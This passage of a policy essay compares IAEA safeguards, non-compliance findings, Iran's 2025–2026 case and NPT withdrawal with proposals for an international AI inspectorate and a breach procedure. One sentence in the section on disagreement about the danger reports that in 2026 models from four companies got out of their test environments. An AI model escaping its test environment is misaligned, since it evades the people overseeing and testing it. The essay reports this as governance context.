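| Syria | Probable undeclared reactor | Non-compliance and report, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | No Council action |
| Iran | Unexplained uranium at undeclared sites | Non-compliance, June 2025; report, September 2026 | 19–3–11; 23–3–8 | Russia and China oppose Council action |

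The Board has treated similar failures differently. Romania's new government discovered its predecessor's plutonium and asked for an inspection, yet the Board reported non-compliance. The Board did not find South Korea non-compliant, although its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium to as much as 77 per cent, close to weapons grade. Carlson says the Board was lenient towards South Korea and Egypt because their failures came from poor training, weak regulators and misunderstandings, which made diversion unlikely. That reasonably distinguishes them from Iran, but not from Romania. A state that feels unfairly treated can cite these cases.

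Support for non-compliance findings fell from 31 votes on Iraq to 17 on Syria, which Findlay sees as evidence that the Board has become more politicised. The September 2026 vote on Iran reversed some of the decline. But Russia and China, which had voted to report Iran in 2006, opposed the report this time.

The Statute also lacks a procedure for closing a case. The Security Council ended the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq in 2007 without declaring that Iraq was back in compliance. In 2009 the agency's legal adviser told American officials that no set process existed. Director General Yukiya Amano sent the Council a letter praising Iraq's cooperation in March 2010, and the Council lifted its weapons-related sanctions that December, years after Iraq's government had changed.

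### Iran from June 2025 to November 2026

The Board's finding of 12 June 2025 concerned uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites in Iran. OODA Loop's *UN nuclear watchdog board finds Iran not complying with obligations* quotes the resolution's reference to "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019". The Board also relied on the second ground, finding that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

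Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The fighting lasted twelve days, and the United States joined in before it ended. Iran then passed its law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged plants, including the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed ones.

In September 2025, the UN sanctions that the Security Council had lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force. Britain, France and Germany triggered their return using a special procedure in the resolution that had lifted them. The Board's finding did not trigger the sanctions' return, and the Board had still not sent its report.

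In November 2025 Kitsell introduced a further resolution on behalf of Britain, France, Germany and the United States (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2025). The Board adopted it and asked Iran to account for its enriched uranium, but Iran did not. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again, and their forces hit nuclear sites a second time.

The Board repeated its demands in a resolution on 10 June 2026. It regretted Iran's failure to remedy its non-compliance over the previous twelve months (Cakirtekin, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks*). JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* notes that Western officials had discussed including a report to the Security Council in the resolution but left it out.

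The Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 454 days after its finding. Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the report required a separate resolution. Niger joined Russia and China in voting against it. One member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*.

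On 13 November Director General Rafael Grossi reported that the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Before the 2025 strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where it is. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Grossi encouraged "incremental steps" to let inspectors return.

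The Board took up his report the following week. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming his country for the interruption would reverse cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The headline indicates that Iran was still refusing unrestricted inspections.

### Can a state withhold data that might guide an attack?

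Iran gives reasons for keeping inspectors away from the bombed sites. Najafi told the Board in September that safe access was "materially impossible", and Iranian officials also argue that inspection data could help an enemy choose its targets. Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* reports that Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi accused Western governments of attacking the plants and then using the disruption as a pretext for a resolution.

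The IAEA acknowledges the attacks created an unprecedented situation but insists verification cannot be delayed. The American ambassador, speaking for the four Western governments, replied that "safeguards obligations are not optional", according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

Iran's complaint cannot excuse the failures that the Board identified in June 2025, because those happened before the bombing. Attackers also did not need confidential files to find the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, whose locations had been public for years. But if Iran declared where it had moved its uranium stockpile, it would give a possible attacker new information. The confidentiality rules in INFCIRC/153 allow the agency to share some details with the Board, and the United States, which has bombed Iran twice, is a member. Iran's fear is therefore reasonable,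 even if it also suits a government with something to hide.

The safeguards agreement provides for cases of real danger. Under paragraph 76(d) of INFCIRC/153, if unusual circumstances require longer limits on access, the state and the agency must promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work. Carlson notes that no one had used this provision by 2022. It would let Iran keep inspectors out of an unstable tunnel, but Iran would have to negotiate in good faith over an alternative. The provision would not let Iran make all access depend on a settlement of the war, as Iran has tried to do.

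### What a finding achieves when a permanent member objects

The Security Council has no duty to act on a report from the IAEA. It can ignore the report, issue a statement or adopt a resolution, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 1993, for example, China opposed strong action against North Korea, so the Council merely "called upon" the country to comply. The Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, more than thirteen years after the IAEA Board's finding, when North Korea had already tested a nuclear weapon.

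The Board's own penalties are weak. In June 1994 the Board suspended the IAEA's non-medical technical aid to North Korea, which withdrew from the agency three days later. North Korea's safeguards agreement remained in force, but the agency had lost one of its few remaining links with the government.

A finding is still useful because it gives other governments a legal and political reason to impose their own sanctions or refuse nuclear exports, and it commits the Board to a position that the accused state must answer. It can also help persuade reluctant powers. Russia and China first abstained in the Board, then voted for several rounds of UN sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. A similar change looks unlikely now because both governments reject the legal basis of the September 2026 report.

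Another drawback is that states under pressure often retaliate. Iran announced its new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the 2025 finding. If the Council cannot act, the Board may lose inspectors' access and gain nothing. This helps explain why the Western governments waited fifteen months to seek the report, though the delay also gave Iran little reason to take the original finding seriously.

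### Making the consequences automatic

Goldschmidt proposes that the Security Council agree on the consequences before the next case arises, when no government knows which of its friends will be involved. The Council would adopt a general resolution covering any state that the IAEA finds in non-compliance. At the agency's request, the Council would then automatically pass three binding resolutions, the later ones only if the state failed to cooperate:

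1. The state would have to give inspectors wider access, including to documents, individuals and certain military workshops, until the agency had concluded that it was hiding nothing.
2. If the Director General reported within 60 days that the state was not cooperating, the Council would order it to suspend enrichment and other sensitive nuclear work.
3. If the state defied both resolutions, all other countries would have to stop military cooperation with it.

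The last penalty would hurt the government more than ordinary people. Goldschmidt also argues that such a rule would probably have led the Board to report Iran in November 2003 rather than February 2006. In 2003 Iran had no operating centrifuge plant at Natanz and seemed willing to negotiate.

The later resolutions would not be automatic, because nothing in the UN Charter would force a permanent member to vote for them. Russia could support the general rule and still veto its use against Iran. It would be safer to write the penalties into the general resolution and have them start when the Board makes its finding. The Council has imposed general duties on all states before, for instance in its 2001 resolution on terrorism. But this approach would require the permanent members to give up their veto in advance, and there is no sign that they want to.

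They did accept something similar for one country. Under the 2015 resolution on Iran, a party to the nuclear deal could complain that Iran was seriously failing to carry it out. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not stop the sanctions from returning in September 2025, but they declared the procedure invalid and refused to enforce them.

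Findlay rejects the idea that the process could be made "machine-like and automatic", because each case has needed diplomacy that the drafters did not foresee. That seems right for the finding of non-compliance itself. Board members might also be less willing to make that finding if they knew that penalties would follow, and they might treat more states as they treated South Korea. Automatic penalties would work best for refusals of access, where the facts are seldom in doubt.

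### Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A state can also try to escape the procedure by withdrawing from the NPT. Article X allows this if the state decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons, but no court or committee decides whether those reasons are good enough.

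On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea counted from the notice it had given in March 1993 and suspended one day before it took effect. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA's Board continued to treat the safeguards agreement as binding and found North Korea in further non-compliance in February 2003, but North Korea had already made the agency's inspectors leave.

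A valid withdrawal from the treaty ends the comprehensive safeguards agreement and the right to inspect under it. Under general treaty law the state remains responsible for earlier breaches, but the agency loses its best means of discovering them. In 2009 the Security Council promised to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay, but it did not take the more useful step of requiring a departing state to keep its existing plants under safeguards. Members of Iran's parliament have threatened to leave the treaty. If Iran gave notice, the agency would have three months to find 440 kilograms of uranium that it has been unable to verify since June 2025.

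### A breach procedure for AI

Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, observes that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet Iran was bombed anyway. Accurate inspection of AI developers would likewise not settle how to respond to a breach. The Security Council would be particularly ill-suited to deciding this, because the United States and China could each veto action against their own developers.

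An AI treaty therefore needs a procedure that its members can carry out themselves. The draft below would fit the inspection system described so far.

| Question | Draft rule | Nuclear experience |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the facts? | The head of the inspecting body, after giving the state seven days to answer | Staff avoid the word "non-compliance" |
| What counts as a breach? | An unreported training run above the threshold, a materially false chip inventory, refused access, or destroyed records | No agreed definition |
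| Who decides? | The finding stands after 14 days unless two thirds of the governing board reject it; the accused state has no vote | Iraq voted on its own case in 1991 |
| Can the state put it right? | It has 30 days to correct the breach and punish the developer | Libya's cooperation spared it sanctions |
| What follows? | Members restrict trade in chips, computing and new models | The Security Council may not act |
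| When does it end? | When inspectors certify compliance, unless the board objects within 14 days | Iraq waited for years |

The procedure takes 51 days from the inspectors' first notice to the penalties. In the 454 days that the Board took to report Iran, Larkfield, the fictional developer with 20,000 H100 chips, could finish 32 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even 51 days may be too slow. Brundage warns that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours, so inspectors should be able to require a developer to pause a disputed run while the procedure continues. A pause is disruptive enough that three technical arbitrators should have to confirm the order within two days.

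A closed list of breaches would let inspectors report facts without making a political judgement, and would protect developers from vague accusations that their models are "unsafe". The list would miss some serious conduct that nobody foresaw, so the board should be able to add to it, but only for future cases. Honest mistakes need separate treatment, because developers would otherwise have a reason to hide them. If Larkfield discovered 40 missing chips and reported them before an inspector asked, the body could record the error without opening a case.

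The reversed vote would make it hard for powerful states to block a finding. No more than six members of the IAEA's 35-member Board have opposed a finding in any recorded vote since 1991, far short of two thirds. Governments might vote differently if trade penalties followed. A mistaken finding could also cost a developer billions of dollars, so the accused state should be able to appeal to the same arbitrators, who could suspend the penalties if the evidence looked weak.

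Nuclear law treats every breach as the state's, whoever runs the plant. For AI, it would be fairer to separate the developer's responsibility from its government's. Suppose the developer Larkfield hid a training run, and its government responded within 30 days by opening the data centre and fining the company. The other members would restrict only Larkfield. If the government protected the company, the restrictions would extend to every large developer in the country. Law-abiding competitors would have a strong reason to press the government to cooperate, though some would suffer for a breach they had no part in.

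These penalties would have the least effect on the United States. American companies design most of the leading chips, and many foreign businesses and hospitals rely on American models. Limiting the ban to new models would reduce the harm to the countries imposing it. American developers would still lose foreign sales, but a government that considered a project vital to its security could accept that loss. Three months' notice of withdrawal would be too short. Chips that a state bought while it was a member should stay under inspection until an inspector confirms their destruction, even if the state leaves.

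Developers and governments would also want assurance that inspection data could not help someone bomb a data centre, sabotage its power supply or steal its models. Satellites can already locate the largest sites, so the sensitive information is mostly inside: the layout of the cooling system, the points where the network enters, and known security flaws. Inspectors could study these on the premises and take away only their conclusions. The governing board, whose members might include an enemy of the inspected state, would learn that an inventory was false but not which room the chips were in. The inspecting body should record who opens each confidential file so it can trace a leak.

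In wartime a state might refuse even this. It could instead give the inspecting body a cryptographic fingerprint of its full inventory, a short code calculated from the list and some random data, and reveal the list itself when the danger had passed. No one could reconstruct the list from the code, but if the state later altered the list, the two would no longer match. Iran could do the same for its uranium. The code couldn't show that the original list was accurate, and inspectors would have to wait until the state revealed the list to check it.

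Members could also promise not to attack or hack declared sites. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement for nuclear plants in 1988 and have exchanged lists of the plants every January since 1992, even during crises. The lists give locations but reveal little about what happens inside, which is probably why both governments have kept sending them.

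## 2023–2026: proposals to copy nuclear safeguards for AI, and the case against

On 22 May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short post called *Governance of Superintelligence*. They expected that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The post did not explain which treaty would create the agency, how its inspectors would get into a company's premises, or what would happen if a company refused.

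People have since used the phrase "IAEA for AI" for quite different institutions. Brundage, who likes the idea, reduces it to two things, access to the world's largest data centres and a staff whom nearly every government trusts to stick to the facts. The published proposals differ most on where the right of access comes from, which this description leaves open.

### From certified governments to a ban

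In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues complained that even supporters of international governance had "only nascent ideas about what sorts of governance would be feasible". They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify each country's regulation of civilian AI, borrowing from the bodies that set aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering standards. National regulators would deal with the companies, and international officials would mostly stay out of them.

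Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. After a lead time, a country might also have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Sanctions often fail because too few governments impose them. Under this proposal, the bans would already be law in every member state, so governments that wanted to spare an offender would have to act together to back out of them.

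This design suits countries with leading developers, because foreign officials would learn few of their secrets. But it would give foreign evaluators little access. A British official might help judge whether American regulators were competent but would have no right to test an American model. The organisation could monitor firms directly only in states that asked for the service. The design also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence agencies.

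Belfield likewise starts with national regulation, which an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor. He would build the agency in five phases: running the first evaluations, developing the existing network of national AI safety institutes, agreeing safeguards at AI summits, monitoring compliance, and trying out audits and inspections of data centres. The right of entry, which the IAEA's Statute already contained in 1957, would therefore come last. Until then, the agency's main leverage would be his Secure Chips Agreement. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if leading models stopped depending on huge amounts of computing.

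Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and added their own, a "conditional" treaty. Under it, developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the company's information security and governance. The network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This would give the institutes far more power than they have now. A British institute could order a pause in California only if the United States had consented in the treaty and passed a law obliging its developers to obey.

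The thresholds that advocates propose in the same review differ by as much as a factor of 10,000. Two researchers, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposed 10²¹ FLOP, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. On the assumptions used earlier, a single H100 chip could reach the lowest threshold in 29 days, so an inspectorate enforcing it would have to monitor almost every university. At PauseAI's threshold, inspectors would deal mainly with large companies.

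The most complete legal text comes from people who want to stop AI development. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the training compute Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Governments would have 120 days to move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared sites, where a new agency would monitor their use continuously.

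The agency could also demand entry to a suspected site if a 15-member council approved the challenge inspection by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on the council without a veto. The host government would then have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. That would address the risk that Larkfield, the fictional developer, could have removed its 600 undeclared chips by lorry overnight. The council could normally approve no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors.

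Other clauses go well beyond nuclear law. Before leaving, a state must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb another country's AI hardware, and the target agrees in advance not to retaliate. The United States and China are unlikely to accept that clause, since each would be permitting attacks on its own data centres. The treaty would give a British evaluator very wide access, but there would be no new frontier models to test.

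Krawec lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a country's nuclear programme, grouped by whether the information comes from the state, from the agency's own work or from elsewhere. For each tool, she looks for an AI equivalent for both model development and computing power. She then rates how practical each equivalent would be by how difficult the technology is, whether one government could introduce it alone, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could work. She takes no position on whether AI needs its own IAEA.

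She discusses three tools at length, and rates them lower the more they depend on legal compulsion. A database of public information gets a high rating. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium one, because developers already publish some safety information and might publish more to head off legislation. A compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware gets a low one. These ratings fairly describe what researchers can do next year, but they are a poor guide to what a treaty should contain, since a treaty would supply the missing legal compulsion.

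| Proposal | Who would check what | Nuclear layers it copies | What an inspector would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | An international body checks national regulators | Agency, national law, penalties through trade | A right to enter firms without their government's invitation |
| Belfield | An agency monitors national regulation and later tries out inspections | Treaty, agency, national law, supply ban | Agreed terms for each site |
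| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes oversee audits of models, security and management | Treaty, inspectorate, power to pause | National laws that make developers obey |
| If Anyone Builds It | A new agency monitors chips and inspects suspected sites | Treaty, agency, protocol, breach procedure | Detailed site procedures and national search powers |
| Krawec | Varies by tool | Working methods | All the legal authority |

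### Copies, chips and private companies

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the fullest case against the analogy in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Chips come closest in AI, but smuggling and future competition weaken control over them, and some developers give their models away. If free models slightly behind the leaders are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling a handful of companies will not limit the most important uses.

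They also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. No single training run turns a country into an AI power, so any threshold for inspection is somewhat arbitrary.

All this counts heavily against plans to keep AI scarce, but much less against inspection, which can still give governments early warning. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that governments should make the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a leading model and becoming widely available. To do that, someone has to notice the ability when it first appears, and an evaluator with a right of access is more likely to notice it than one who needs the developer's permission.

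Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on standards bodies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization. Trager and colleagues also borrow from that organisation, so the two camps disagree more about the label "nuclear" than about institutions.

A different problem, raised in a September 2026 essay in the American journal Foreign Affairs and reproduced in Russian in Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, is that governments built nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas private companies develop AI faster than governments can regulate it. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* adds that one chief executive can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. National laws have largely solved the problem of private ownership for nuclear plants, but nuclear procedures offer little help with the speed of AI development.

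### Disagreement about the danger

Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed every government what a nuclear weapon could do. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that AI has had no equivalent, and that experts still dispute whether, when and how it might cause a catastrophe. In 2026, models from four leading companies got out of their test environments. These incidents alarmed Washington, but the Foreign Affairs essay doubts that they will sustain political support for lasting oversight, because they caused no widespread damage and meant little to most people.

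Brundage replies that governments need not agree about everything. Hardly anyone wants AI systems to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to produce, so a treaty could begin with minimum standards for those dangers. However, minimum standards may not cover the next dispute. Britain and the United States, for instance, share these fears but still quarrelled over who should test Mythos 5.1 first.

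The history of non-proliferation also shows that enemies can cooperate on a dangerous technology. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in the 1960s, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Washington and Moscow responded, in the middle of the Cold War, with what Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls a "tacit partnership" to limit their spread. This is weaker evidence that rivals will accept limits on themselves, because the two superpowers exempted their own plants, whereas the United States and China would have to open their own developers to inspection.

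Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, contend that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more cautious. He thinks the two governments might agree to warn each other of large training runs if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that expected to win such a monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival. Daley's condition seems right, but inspectors cannot bring it about, because it depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe about the race. Some people in both capitals probably think one side will win it.

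### Iran and the limits of inspection

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (June 2023) rejected the IAEA as a model for AI but credited the agency with helping to hold back proliferation, "including thus far in Iran". After two wars since then, Iran is now the obvious example of the agency's limits.

Brundage concludes that an IAEA for AI might be necessary but would not be enough. He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could detect large-scale enrichment in Iran, but it was much harder to establish whether the country had decided to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about that. In AI, inspectors might track the ten largest data centres without learning that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed research.

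Wasil finds similar limits in the chemical weapons regime. Its members suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia protected Syria from harsher measures at the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the inspectorate did not open an official investigation.

The Foreign Affairs essay also argues that the nuclear regime's reputation is inflated. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have nuclear weapons and got them.

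Inspection can be useful even though, as these cases show, inspectors can't force a government to back down. Governments that apply pressure need to know whom to press and about what. Wasil considers the IAEA's reports essential to the investigation of Iran in the 2000s. A deal followed in 2015, but the United States weakened it by withdrawing in 2018. Brundage finds it plausible that the later crisis would not have happened had the deal survived. Wasil also argues that an AI agreement need not be permanent to be worthwhile, because ten or thirty years of imperfect compliance could give researchers time to learn how to control more advanced systems.

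The objection is strongest against treaties that promise to prevent dangerous AI. A British evaluator who only wants to know what Mythos 5.1 can do would benefit from a right of access even if the Security Council never enforced it.

### How much doubt to accept

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley stresses that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

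A rough calculation supports him. If one of 20 suspicious tremors in a year were a bomb, inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 35 per cent chance with seven. Both are far from certainty, and no scientific principle makes either sufficient. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Similarly, no scientific principle determines the limit of 20 challenge inspections in the If Anyone Builds It draft, and the draft's commentary calls its figures guesses.

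Daley expects the difficulty to be worse in AI because each solution creates a new problem. Closer monitoring of a data centre gives a rival more assurance but also more clues to valuable secrets. If governments restrict what monitors can see, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand closer monitoring. Better analysis helps monitors catch cheating but also lets them extract more secrets from the same readings.

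One possible reply is to rely more on people and less on instruments. AI Frontiers also published an article arguing that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies without waiting for futuristic technology. This would reduce doubt considerably but expose even more secrets, so it would solve only half of Daley's problem. Technical work could ease the trade-off, for example with chips that prove how they were used without revealing the training method, but governments would still have to choose a number.

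The negotiators who banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 started with what governments could check most easily, and their choice is an argument for two governments doing the same with AI. Daley treats advance warning of large training runs as more attainable than a limit on what AI systems can do.

### Did nuclear safeguards also start small?

Belfield, a supporter, answers critics who find these beginnings inadequate by noting that the nuclear regime took decades to build. He expects the first AI institutions to create pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riding. The nuclear history partly supports him, since the IAEA's first general procedures covered only small reactors.

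But the agency had broad inspection powers on paper from the day its Statute took effect, so states could widen safeguards by consenting to powers that already existed. The AI safety institutes have no such powers. Their access did not grow steadily into a right after 2023, and it was interrupted in September 2026. Most of the later nuclear reforms followed a shock and then took years to agree. An AI agreement can start small, but it should include a legal right of entry to at least a few sites so that later reforms have something to extend.

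### Proposals and politics in late 2026

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026), relaying Reuters, describes its two main tasks as setting standards for containing such systems and keeping a registry of serious security incidents, which would eventually become public. The scientists also wanted developers to keep new models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Such oversight would be hard without site visits, but the article mentions no right of entry. Days earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

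Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. After President Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government calls the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The next day Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The next exchange between the two governments is due by November. Neither arrangement entitles officials to verify what the other government tells them, though the talks could become a place to negotiate inspections.

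Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley with presidential ambitions, wants to go further. He has called for an AI treaty with inspections among countries, modelled on Soviet–American arms agreements, according to Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026), but this is one politician's proposal. In November Martin and Kelly followed their argument for restraint with *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, in which they say outsiders could verify and independently audit constraints on how companies develop and release frontier AI.

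Other proposals concern American companies and officials. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place independent examiners inside AI companies, on the model of federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. Federal agencies would also define hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. LaRoche and Panda (2026) also put domestic measures first, arguing in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

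They have a good practical point, since foreign inspectors would depend on national officials. A domestic inspectorate could also operate for years without admitting anyone from abroad. If Congress creates one, it could include a clause allowing the inspectorate to accompany inspectors under a future treaty. The clause would add little burden and could avoid some of the delay the United States had with its Additional Protocol, which took a decade to bring into force.
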